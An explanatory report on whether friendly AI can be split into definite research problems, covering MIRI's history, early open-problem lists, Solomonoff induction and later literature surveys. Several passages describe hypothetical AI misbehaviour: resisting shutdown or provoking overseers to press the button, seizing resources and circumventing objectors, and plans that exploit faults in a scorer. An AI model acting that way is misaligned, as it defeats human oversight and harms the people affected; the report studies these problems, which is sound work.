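# Can friendly AI be split into definite research problems that existing mathematics and machine learning can solve?

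## The problem and the claim that it divides into parts

Friendly AI is the older name for the problem of building a very capable artificial intelligence that reliably acts well towards people. The term also refers to the resulting AI. Yudkowsky (2001) set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He defined friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A short introduction from the same year, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity.

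Yudkowsky used "friendly" to describe how an AI behaves, and did not mean that programmers should copy the human instinct for friendship into a machine. He applied the word to every AI past the planning threshold, including AIs far beyond human ability that have improved their own design, which made the standard severe. A safeguard that works only while the AI is fairly unintelligent, or only while it believes something false, does not meet this standard because it will stop working as the AI improves. This report uses "friendly AI" to mean an AI that is more capable than humans and has goals that are good for people and stay good as it changes itself.

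### Why anyone thought it hard

A natural first thought is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself how to behave. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, replied that a search for effective plans can serve any goal at all, so nothing about intelligence makes an agent's goals decent. (They added that the supposed link fails even among humans, some of whom are clever and immoral.)

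An AI can then harm people without being hostile to them. Nearly any goal is easier for it to reach if it has more resources and isn't switched off. Suppose an AI's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It has a reason to turn the resources people live on into computing hardware, and to get around people who object. Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubted that confining the AI would solve this, because people would have to outwit something more ingenious than they are. They also thought that a team that did manage to confine its AI would have less careful rivals close behind.

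So a great deal depends on the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, writing for the online magazine Edge, warned that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". Bostrom's story about paperclips shows that patching a bad goal is harder than it looks. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) retells a version in which an AI has the modest task of making one million paperclips and then shutting down safely. The AI can never be quite certain of the count, and counting again always makes it a little more certain, so it has a reason to convert the planet into counting equipment.

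Even a goal that an AI's designers sincerely endorse may be a bad one to make permanent. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined the ancient Greeks building machines that then ran the world by Greek values, including the acceptance of slavery. A friendly AI has to leave room for people to improve their morals.

Burden also notes a weakness in these arguments. Many of them assume that the AI maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average. Humans do not obviously behave like that, so human-level intelligence does not require it, and Burden leaves open whether far more capable systems would. The counting argument depends heavily on this assumption, but the argument about resources depends on it less, because even an agent that only plans well towards some goal benefits from having more resources.

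### From friendly AI to AI alignment

MIRI switched from the term "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in the autumn of 2014. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor writing as a member of MIRI dated the change from the institute's drafts, which had "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda on 23 December under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The agenda, now titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is the same idea as friendly AI.

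It is less clear who coined the term "alignment". The forum post *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it to a November 2014 essay in which Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem", and dates its wider spread to 2018. The MIRI contributor in *When was the term AI alignment coined* also remembered Russell suggesting it, but when another participant asked Russell in person, he said he had not coined it.

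According to the same contributor, MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase so that people would not mistake value learning for the whole problem, since MIRI regarded it as one part among several. Value learning means having an AI infer from data what people want, instead of giving it a hand-written goal.

The word "alignment" has since come to cover more than friendliness. Burden calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, an AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned but not friendly. In current use, AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good, though what those people intend may not be good.

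### Three claims that travel together

A decomposition divides a problem into subproblems that people mean to solve separately and then combine. Friendly AI had one from the beginning. Yudkowsky distinguished content (getting a certain decision right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn what is friendly) and structure (building an AI that wants to learn it). He thought only structure was peculiar to friendly AI, while content and acquisition resembled ordinary AI problems of gaining and correcting skills and beliefs. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but that anyone who built an AI intelligent enough to need friendliness would already have solved the general version of acquisition.

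Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the problem differently. He listed three problems: keeping a well-specified goal fixed while an AI modifies itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity by accident. He considered the first relatively straightforward in theory and the last the hard part. The two divisions do not match, though both could be valid, just as a car can be divided by function or by supplier. But a tidy list is weak evidence that the problem itself naturally divides that way.

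People who are optimistic about decomposition tend to assert three things at once:

1. The problem has definite subproblems.
2. Existing mathematics and machine learning can solve most of them.
3. The work requires no philosophical breakthrough.

In 2014, an online commenter who thought safety researchers were overlooking useful academic papers made all three claims in two short paragraphs. The claims are separate, and some people have held the first while rejecting one of the others.

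Soares and Fallenstein believe the problem has definite subproblems, and they name several on which they expect immediate progress. They expect this to be progress towards a theory that nobody has yet. They compare the situation with computer chess, which had a precise goal for more than a century before it had a method. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Poe could have defined checkmate exactly, but he lacked the idea of a tree of possible moves that a program explores and backs out of. Claude Shannon used that idea in 1950 to describe an ideal solution.

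Friendly AI could divide into definite subproblems even if solving them requires philosophy. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* places each subproblem at one of the stages named in its title, using the study of causation as a model. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. On this view, philosophy is an early stage of the work on each subproblem, and a risky one, because people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into machines.

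The same piece uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives simpler explanations more weight, as a cautionary example. Some sophisticated thinkers thought it completely solved the problem of learning from experience. MIRI held that it falls short for fairly subtle reasons, and that a similar mistake could be fatal in the first self-improving AI.

Existing methods could solve most of the problem and still leave an essential part unsolved. Suppose that published techniques solve nine subproblems out of ten, and that the tenth is to say what a good outcome would be. The project would still need philosophical work. Someone else might think the philosophy is finished but expect to need fifty years of new mathematics. A success for one borrowed technique therefore supports the claim about existing methods for one part of the problem, but provides little evidence for the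 other two claims.

### Four tests for a decomposition

Yudkowsky insisted that success requires winning "on every critical stage of the problem", and that one can fail as easily on the last step as on the first. If he is right, it is not enough for some of the parts to be good research topics. Four questions help to judge a proposed division.

A part of the friendly AI problem is well-posed, in a looser sense than the mathematical one, if it is stated precisely enough that people would agree on whether a proposed solution solves it. Ray Solomonoff's original induction problem meets this standard. In it, an agent sees one bit per turn from its environment, tries to predict the bits that follow, and gets a score for its predictions. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent problem for an agent that is part of the environment it is learning about. Their statement of this "technical problem"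 is a series of questions, including which environments to consider and how to score the agent. They are asking for a well-posed problem, and nobody can yet check an answer the way one can check a proof.

The hardest claim to verify is that the parts cover the whole problem, because a list doesn't show what is missing from it. Researchers sometimes acknowledge the gaps. Soares and Fallenstein limited their agenda to topics that were tractable, specific to alignment, short of researchers and unsafe to delegate to machines. They left out program verification, the use of proofs to check that software does what it should, because many people already worked on it. But they also called it absolutely crucial for very reliable programs, so solving every problem on their list would still leave work to do.

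The parts of the problem may be hard to work on separately. Yudkowsky noted that subgoals are useful because one can often deal with some aspects of a problem in isolation, but that they also get entangled, so that achieving one blocks another. For example, it is hard to give an AI its goal first and add a willingness to be switched off afterwards, because the right value to assign to shutdown depends on everything else the AI values. Burden summarises an analysis of this problem by Soares and colleagues. If the value of shutdown is too low compared with the AI's other options, the AI resists. If it is too high, the AI has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If designers tune the value so that the AI is indifferent, the AI has a reason to gamble, and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

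Even if two parts are both well-posed and each has a solution that passes every check its makers devised, the system that combines those solutions can still fail.

### Two good parts that fail together

Suppose one team builds a scorer, a program that rates how good a plan would be for people. A second team builds a planner, which searches through 10,000 plans and carries out the one with the top score. The first team tests its scorer on a large random sample of plans and finds that it rates about 99.9% of them correctly. The second team confirms that its planner always finds the highest-scoring plan, so both teams have done what they set out to do.

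Suppose the scorer misjudges ten of 10,000 plans, and those ten are bad plans that it rates above all the others. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it will always pick a bad one, even though the scorer misjudges only one plan in a thousand.

Whether the planner picks a mistake depends on where the mistakes fall in the ranking. If they were spread evenly through it, the top plan would be a mistake in only one search in a thousand. If the scorer only ever underrated good plans, the planner would pass over the mistakes. The example describes a bad case, but it should be taken seriously because a plan can reach the top either by being good or by exploiting a fault in the scorer, and a wider search finds more plans of both kinds. Soares and Fallenstein cite a real instance, a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit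 that produces a regular signal. The algorithm arrived at a circuit that used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

In the table, misjudged plans are still assumed to outrank all others, but the planner draws its plans at random. With *n* plans, the chance of picking a misjudged one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans searched | Chance of picking a misjudged plan |
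|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The scorer is the same in every row, but the planner improves, and each improvement makes the whole system worse. Lowering the last figure to 1% would require cutting the scorer's error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million, or to about one in a hundred million if the planner searched a million plans. The team building the scorer can't know how accurate to make it without knowing how hard the other team's planner will search, so the two problems are not separate, in addition to their solutions failing to combine.

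This does not rule out decomposition. Yudkowsky thought it more efficient to model how subgoals interact than to consider every combination of actions in isolation. The teams can likewise address the interaction between the search and the scorer by adding the task of making the scorer reliable on exactly the plans that a strong search selects. They then have to ask whether that task is well-posed.

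### The cases

Nine cases follow, from 2010 to 2026. They start with the first lists of open problems and the 2014 claim about unused academic papers. Two concern learning what people want, from pairwise comparisons and from observed behaviour. The next cases cover theorems about self-trust and logical uncertainty, the lists that researchers wrote for a machine learning audience, and the view that the core of the problem is philosophy. The last two are a programme that works backwards from a safety argument and the 2026 attempts to hand subproblems to AI systems. In most cases somebody committed to a particular list, method or theorem, to which the four tests can be applied. The philosophical objection is included because it challenges the idea of making such a list at all.

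## The first lists of open problems, 2010 to 2013

The Singularity Institute had promoted friendly AI for almost a decade before it told outsiders which problems to work on. In December 2010 the user multifoliaterose asked on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had created, whether anyone could name those problems. *Friendly AI research and taskification* (multifoliaterose, 2010) argued that systematic progress had to wait until somebody broke friendly AI into tasks, and expressed doubt that anyone had.

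The argument depends on a distinction between tasks and problems. Making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for someone who has the ingredients and knows how, but a problem for someone without bread, who would waste time treating it as a task. To "taskify" a problem is to divide it until a person knows how to start each piece. multifoliaterose thought that every solvable problem can be divided this way, but that doing so does not guarantee a solution.

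On this view, history looks more encouraging than it should because people remember successes like the moon landing and forget the failures. Mathematicians still don't know whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers like 6, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors), although the question goes back to ancient Greece. That question is fully well-posed, so knowing that a problem passes the first of the four tests helps very little in predicting when it will be solved.

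multifoliaterose could imagine a route to general AI through better approximations of known mathematical ideals. Friendliness was another matter. How would one even begin to make an AI recognise humans as beings that matter, without knowing how the AI represents anything?

A participant in the institute's Visiting Fellows programme, speaking personally, replied that "lists of hundreds of subproblems" already existed. When another reader took this to mean that hundreds of problems needed solving, the participant explained that nobody knew which ones needed solving, or whether the lists stated them correctly.

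Yudkowsky put a reflective decision theory at the top of his list of theoretical problems, meaning an account of rational choice that covers an agent's decision to modify the part of itself that does the modifying. multifoliaterose thought this sounded like general AI research. Another participant had stopped giving self-modification priority, because an AI that takes only one action seemed to keep its goals stable automatically. Someone objected that this left the AI to handle an issue that its designers did not understand. Even people who took friendly AI seriously did not agree that reflective decision theory was a separate part of the problem.

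One commenter thought the problem was easy to divide. Researchers would use neuroscience to work out human values and how people think about ethics, automate that thinking and apply it to the values, then give the result to a general AI as its goal. The commenter saw this as a programme "full of highly concrete tasks". Others doubted that brain research could find a theory of ethics in people whose ideas about ethics are confused. The plan outlines the whole problem, but none of its steps is yet a task in the sandwich sense.

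Another reader pointed out that nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1939, yet people had built and used one six years later. multifoliaterose then found that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and decided to give such expert pessimism less weight. This history is a good reason not to call friendly AI hopeless, but it leaves the research tasks undefined, and multifoliaterose still thought the institute's programme too broad to make progress.

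### Muehlhauser's list of 2011

Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011, made a more serious attempt that year in *So You Want to Save the World*. He sorted roughly thirty questions into three groups: safe AI architectures, safe AI goals, and strategy. The strategy group was the longest and included questions about fundraising, arms races and how to deal with governments.

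The architecture group began with ways of designing an agent, including Yudkowsky's reflective decision theory. Yudkowsky held that existing theories have trouble here because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

Another problem on the list was how an AI can keep its goals when its model of the world changes. Suppose an AI's goal is to protect people, and its model treats people as basic objects. If it adopts a better model that contains only particles, its goal refers to nothing until something specifies which arrangements of particles count as people. The researcher Peter de Blanc had analyzed this problem mathematically in 2011, but Muehlhauser thought his suggested solutions needed more work.

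Muehlhauser also asked for good approximations to Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence. Computer scientists had shown that both exact and approximate inference are intractable in general, but they had several methods, such as random sampling, that worked well enough in practice.

On goals, Muehlhauser asked how to derive a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) from what humans want. Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people's choices break the rules that any such function must obey. Economists and computer scientists could estimate preferences for narrow purposes, such as building a program that helps with one kind of decision, but Muehlhauser wanted a far more general method.

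He then asked how to extrapolate values, which means working out what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Philosophers had mostly shown that particular approaches fail. He added the problem of how to act while uncertain which moral theory is right, in case nobody settled such questions in time.

The table sorts these entries by the kind of work that existed in 2011.

| Entry | What researchers had | Kind of problem in 2011 |
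|---|---|---|
| Reflective decision theory | A known obstacle and no theory that avoided it | Mathematics, with unsettled concepts |
| Goals that survive a new world model | A formal treatment with tentative solutions | Mathematics, with unsettled concepts |
| Approximate Bayesian inference | Proofs of difficulty and working algorithms | Machine learning |
| Utility function from human wants | Methods for narrow domains | Machine learning and economics, with a philosophical gap |
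| Value extrapolation | Arguments that some approaches fail | Philosophy |
| Acting under moral uncertainty | First proposals | Philosophy |

The list supports the claim that universities already had useful methods, but mostly for the problems least related to friendliness. Existing methods were strongest on approximate inference, which nearly every AI project needs, and weakest on value extrapolation, which hardly anyone needs except to build a friendly AI.

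Muehlhauser warned that defining each problem is part of the problem, and cited the mathematician Richard Bellman on how hard it is to turn a verbal problem into an exact one. He expected that most of his entries were badly stated and that many would break into dozens of smaller ones. He was optimistic because others had made vague ideas exact, as Claude Shannon did with information and Ray Solomonoff did with induction. These are real precedents, but they are all successes, and multifoliaterose had warned about lists of successes.

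### A public list with a secret part

In an earlier post, *Open Problems*, Muehlhauser had described what a good list would look like. His models were the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematics and the three puzzles of Henri Poincaré that Einstein answered in 1905. For each friendly AI problem, he wanted a precise definition, an account of how it interacts with the others, pointers to existing research, and suggestions for what to try next.

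A reader said that the Manhattan Project would never have published a list of questions whose answers let someone build a nuclear bomb, and asked whether this plan marked a change of policy at the institute. Muehlhauser said he knew of no change and hoped to publish only definitions that reduce the risk of catastrophe.

He returned to the idea a year later. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, wanted Yudkowsky to spend a month writing up the problems, after which a research team would turn them into an academic document. He put the cost at two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000. He named five problems as safe to publish:

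- a version of Solomonoff induction based on second-order logic, a more expressive kind of logic
- a "non-Cartesian" version, in which the reasoner is part of the world
- deriving utility functions from realistic models of how humans decide
- making value extrapolation formal
- economic models of self-improving systems

He wrote that much of the remaining agenda should stay secret for the same reasons that one might hide the DNA sequence of a synthetic supervirus.

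Muehlhauser thought that most of the architecture work would bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, since a better way of reasoning helps an AI with any goal. But he also thought that nobody could build a friendly AI without that work. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a further list of questions, includes whether it is safe to discuss decision theories at all.

The supervirus comparison fits answers better than questions. A DNA sequence is most of a recipe, but a rival can't build anything from a question such as "how should an agent reason about changing itself?" The Manhattan Project comparison is closer, because a rival could learn where to look from a good list of questions. But Muehlhauser had just conceded that researchers could hardly state most of the problems. In 2010, multifoliaterose had already called such secrecy "highly dubious", arguing that the study of general AI was primitive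 and that friendliness research would not speed up unfriendly AI much. Secrecy also had a definite drawback, because people who had not seen the rest of the agenda could not tell the institute what was missing.

The document was slow to appear. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said one of his next tasks was to describe open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

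### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

About a week later, on 4 November 2013, MIRI published *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. If subproblems do pass through those three stages, a vague entry on a list isn't necessarily a defect, because it may be at an early stage. The argument depends mostly on the example of causal inference, so it matters how well that example fits.

People have long asked whether observation alone can reveal what causes what. With two variables, it generally can't. If people who own umbrellas also own raincoats, that doesn't show whether one purchase leads to the other. But with three or more variables, statistical dependence can settle some causal relations under plausible assumptions, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Theory of Causation*.

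Rain and a lawn sprinkler on a timer are unrelated, but each is correlated with wet grass. Among days when the grass is wet, rain and the sprinkler are related, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run. If wet grass were a common cause of the other two, they would be related overall but unrelated among days with equally wet grass. The observations therefore favour arrows that run from rain and the sprinkler to the grass.

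The inference assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no causal influences cancel out exactly. A researcher can use the mathematics to work out what follows from these assumptions, but not to check whether they hold for her data. Pearl (2013), in *The Mathematics of Causal Inference*, claimed that elementary mathematics could now solve practical problems long regarded as metaphysical or unmanageable. That seems fair for many practical problems, but the philosophical question became a narrower one about what one can learn given certain assumptions.

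The history was also less orderly than the three stages suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the 1920s and especially to the biologist Sewall Wright. One reader of MIRI's piece remarked that Wright had correctly formalised and solved the case of linear relationships, and belonged with both the mathematicians and the engineers. Wright made this early progress while working on a practical problem in biology, before philosophers had finished their part, which is mildly encouraging for people who want to start on friendly AI before its philosophy is settled. But Wright could check his methods against real data, while researchers in 2013 had no superhuman AI on which to test theirs.

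MIRI's other examples included superrationality, an idea from game theory, and toy versions of stable self-modification, though it said the toy versions did not solve the philosophical problem. Solomonoff induction is the most instructive example because its mathematics is finished, so we can see what the mathematics left out.

### What Solomonoff induction settles

The philosophical question is why past observations should count as evidence about the future. After seeing 0101010101, most people expect a 0. But a rule that prints 01 five times and then 1 forever fits the data just as well.

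Solomonoff's answer, in 1964, was to consider every computer program that could have produced the data and to trust the short ones more. Fix a universal computer, one that can imitate any other. The weight of a string of bits *x* is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*. (It leaves out programs that only add bits to a shorter program already in the sum.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), the weight of the string with a 1 added divided by the weight of the string so far.

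Suppose only two programs fit the data above. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, and the other is 20 bits long and follows the odd rule. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−20, so the first counts 1,024 times as much, and the probability of a 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 arrives instead, the first program is ruled out and the second has all the weight.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that if a computable process generates the data, even one that involves chance, such a method's predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg also gives a bound on the method's loss, which has a short proof. A predictor's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The method is a weighted mixture of predictors, so the probability it gives to any sequence is at least *w* times the probability given by a member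 with weight *w*. Taking logarithms shows that the method's total loss exceeds that member's by at most −log *w*. For a member with weight 1/1,024, this is 10 bits, however long the sequence.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argued that universal induction also deals with old puzzles such as the paradox of the ravens, in which a white shoe seems to support the claim that all ravens are black.

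### What it leaves out

No computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg shows why with a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable pattern must itself be uncomputable.

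One can still approximate Solomonoff's predictions, but a longer calculation is not guaranteed to give a closer answer. Shannon's ideal chess program was also impractical, but it was a finite calculation. In 2013 MIRI reported that engineers had gotten approximations of Solomonoff induction to work only for very limited applications.

The prediction also depends on the choice of computer. On a different universal machine, the odd rule might take 10 bits and the regular one 20, and the prediction in the example would flip to 99.9% for a 1. By a well-known theorem, program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable prediction method, one can pick a machine and a limit on computing time that make it an "approximation" of Solomonoff's, so advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method.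 He also doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the method's success, because the proofs need only that every computable hypothesis has some weight. He concludes that anyone who builds a real learning system still has to choose its assumptions and think about when they hold, much as with causal inference.

For friendly AI, it matters more that Solomonoff's predictor sits outside the world it receives bits from. *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, from a series by the LessWrong writer RobbBB, takes its name from Descartes, who separated mind from matter. Every hypothesis in the mixture is a computable process, and the predictor is uncomputable, so no hypothesis exactly describes a world that contains the predictor. The formula also has no term for the fact that an AI runs on hardware it can damage or rewrite, or that its calculations are events in the world it is trying to predict.

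In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai suggested a deeper limit, that every formal version of induction may miss something that informal reasoning allows. Dai considered a version based on second-order logic, like the first item in Muehlhauser's proposal. By Alfred Tarski's theorem, a sufficiently strong formal system can't define truth for its own statements. The system therefore couldn't describe a device that always recognised such truths, and a reasoner using it would rule the device out whatever the evidence. A person would think such a device very unlikely but could still be persuaded that it existed.

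### The lists against the four tests

Approximate inference is well-posed, like Solomonoff's original problem, but most of the other entries were not. The clearest sign is that informed people disagreed about which ones had been solved. A reader of the 2012 proposal thought that updateless decision theory, then a recent account of choice, had dealt with the non-Cartesian item well enough to take it off the list. In the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, one participant argued that a problem counts as solved once it is reduced to another that needs solving anyway. Another disagreed with that use of "solved", and thought that at most "one aspect of one aspect" of a large problem had been reduced to an unsolved one.

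Muehlhauser was sure that he had forgotten many problems and that there were many more he did not know of. He also deliberately left the dangerous ones out of the published part of the 2012 agenda, so that part could not be a complete list.

The entries also depended on one another. In the comments on *Open Problems*, Muehlhauser said that solving some problems would make others unnecessary, but that nobody knew which. A project that copies human brains into computers faces different questions from one that writes an AI from scratch. Nobody can specify "protect people" exactly for an AI without knowing how it represents the world, so much of the work on goals has to wait for the work on architecture. Yet by Muehlhauser's own account, an architecture finished without good goals is dangerous.

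As for whether solutions would work together, none of these lists came with a design into which anyone could fit them.

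## A 2014 claim about unused academic papers, and later searches of the literature

Muehlhauser had wanted every open problem to come with pointers to existing research. In 2014 a LessWrong commenter claimed that a good deal of useful research already existed and that people working on friendly AI did not know about it. The claim appeared in the comments under *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a personal essay about becoming a better person by practising virtues instead of planning backwards from a final goal.

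The commenter saw friendly AI as a set of definite subproblems that researchers could work through one by one, without a breakthrough in philosophy. According to the commenter, searches for material on friendly AI often turned up "a round dozen papers" from ordinary machine learning that nobody in the field had cited. The commenter called these low-hanging fruit, meaning useful results that were easy to get. Where there were none, the commenter thought harder mathematics or empirical science could deal with most of the major problems.

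### "Name three"

One reader replied, "Name three." The reader argued that people are unlikely to solve part of Friendly AI by accident, because its difficulties are counterintuitive, and that it was far more likely that someone with a vague idea of the problem had found a paper that sounded relevant and wondered why MIRI wasn't citing it.

The commenter offered two papers. One was about learning a utility function from pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two options is better. The commenter liked that it used supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, instead of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions. The commenter expected reinforcement learning to go wrong in well-known ways in a general AI. The other paper was about induction algorithms that work at several levels of abstraction. The commenter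 gave no titles, and the descriptions are too general to identify either paper.

Both topics match entries on the earlier lists. Muehlhauser had asked how to derive a utility function from what humans want. Pairwise comparisons are one source of data for that, and they later became a standard source for training language models. A comparison records which of two options somebody preferred when asked, but not what that person would prefer after learning more, which was a separate question on Muehlhauser's list.

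It is less clear which problem the second paper would help with. Using several levels of abstraction might help an AI keep its goals when its model of the world changes. The commenter instead had in mind "naturalized induction", another name for the non-Cartesian problem in Muehlhauser's 2012 proposal. Describing the world at more levels doesn't by itself include the predictor in the description. The commenter said only that the paper could be useful if someone put more thought and expertise into it.

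A paper is relevant to your problem if it offers a method for a similar one, but it solves your problem only if the method's assumptions also hold in your case and the result passes whatever check you would accept. The commenter agreed when pressed, and said that nobody was solving friendly AI unintentionally, but that there was "a lot we can build on". This claim is more modest than the original and easier to believe.

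Resemblance can mislead even people who know the mathematics. Elsewhere in the thread, participants argued about whether a general learning program could do without a utility function. One pointed out that existing learning algorithms all seem to have something like one. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into classes, looks for the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Another participant replied that such a program finds the best value of a formula and does not plan a sequence of actions. Both descriptions are fair. The word "maximising" can mean quite different things in a theorem about a margin and a theorem about an agent's goals.

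The critic's argument was about probability, and an example with invented numbers shows its limits. Suppose a search returns 1,000 papers, five of which would help with a hard part of friendly AI. A searcher with a rough idea of the problem picks out 90% of the useful papers, but also 2% of the others. That leaves about 24 papers, of which four or five are useful. A dozen of those 24 would include about two useful ones. The critic would be right about most of the dozen, but the commenter would still have found something useful, provided that somebody who understood the problem was willing to read all twelve.

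The commenter therefore asked the critic for a written account of how friendly AI problems differ from ordinary AI problems. The request was reasonable, because Muehlhauser had wanted to keep much of the agenda secret, and outsiders could hardly search for papers on problems that nobody would describe to them. MIRI's December 2014 agenda is partly such an account, because MIRI selected topics specific to alignment.

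Two examples are not much evidence for a claim about dozens of papers. The commenter, who admitted to being a relative beginner with little time to search, expected that there was more to find, and nobody in the exchange showed otherwise.

### Basic research without a roadmap

A second critic, who had worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, objected to how MIRI chose its problems. The critic quoted the US National Science Foundation's definitions, under which basic research is done "without thought of practical ends" and applied research is done to find ways of meeting a recognised need. The critic argued that MIRI was doing basic research, because nobody could say how much each topic would contribute. The commenter had written that people were "pretty sure" friendly AI would need a theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident to be in mathematical claims that one has not proved.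 The critic thought that people who were only pretty sure needed to do some planning first.

The critic wanted MIRI to first list the ways to reach a good outcome and the ways people might build general AI, friendly or not. MIRI would then narrow these to a few likely scenarios and work out what made each one safer or more dangerous. Its workshops would work on the factors that would be most useful to understand.

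For comparison, the critic described biologists at Ames who had spent decades studying the effects of weightlessness so that people could survive a trip to Mars. In the critic's view, this research was unnecessary because a steel tether costing a few thousand dollars would let the spacecraft spin and produce artificial gravity.

But one can see that the tether would replace the biology only if one knows roughly what the spacecraft looks like, and nobody had a comparable design for a friendly AI. The ranking the critic wanted also depended partly on results nobody had yet, since solving some problems would make others unnecessary. Still, one can start with a rough ranking and improve it, and the critic was right that an unranked public list gives a newcomer little idea of where to start.

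The commenter replied that much of the planning took place in a Facebook group called "Open Problems in Friendly AI", and sketched a three-part plan. Researchers would design an agent that stays stable as it improves itself, learns its utility function from human data, and has a decision theory that handles unusual kinds of choice as well as ordinary ones. To the commenter's limited knowledge, anyone who had all three parts had "a working plan for a Friendly AI".

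This plan is a decomposition, so the four tests apply to it, and it is weakest on coverage. The commenter called human preferences the big, scary, hard problem of friendly AI, and described utility learning as a way around it. Another participant split friendly AI into two parts: a program that can modify itself freely while still correctly following its goals, and a set of goals that ensures friendliness. The commenter's plan covers getting goals into the machine, but not checking that those goals are good. If the human data are misleading or the humans are wrong, an agent could satisfy all three requirements and still be unfriendly.

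Some participants hoped to avoid the problem by building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and using it to do the remaining work. Someone replied that this plan assumed the hard part, building a safe and usable oracle, was already done.

### Maps by experts and a search by rule

Others later surveyed the research more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, produced a survey and map of research topics in 2015. Andrew Critch and David Krueger set out 29 research directions in 2020, and Critch also rated existing academic fields by how much they could help. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside again claimed that easy progress was available in safety research. All of this is expert judgement, which the first critic thought the 2014 commenter lacked, but another expert might have judged differently.

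*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is a systematic review of AI safety research, meaning a review with written rules that others can follow and criticise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of published research, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper also had to contain a word connected with some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They finished searching on 1 November 2023 and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They then added 117 more by snowball sampling, which here meant following citations outwards from 11 influential papers.

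After reading titles and abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven. They dropped a paper if it was not mainly about AI, if its results applied only to a very specific use, or if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI.

The rule about motivation makes the review a poor test of the 2014 claim. The commenter meant papers that were useful for friendly AI but written for other purposes. The rule would exclude a statistician's paper on pairwise comparisons that never mentioned safety, however useful it was. The review describes the work of people who already thought of themselves as making AI safer.

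Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The table lists the types from most to fewest papers, with an example of each from the work they cite.

| Risk type | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Testing whether a model copes with corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Finding human concepts inside a neural network |
| System misspecification | Making a trained model forget some of its data |
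| Lack of control enforcement | Using human feedback to make language models follow instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | A benchmark for agents that must learn without breaking constraints |
| Adversarial attacks | Training a model against inputs designed to fool it |
| Non-stationary distributions | Training a model to work on data from a new source |
| Undesirable behaviour | What happens when an agent can change its own code |

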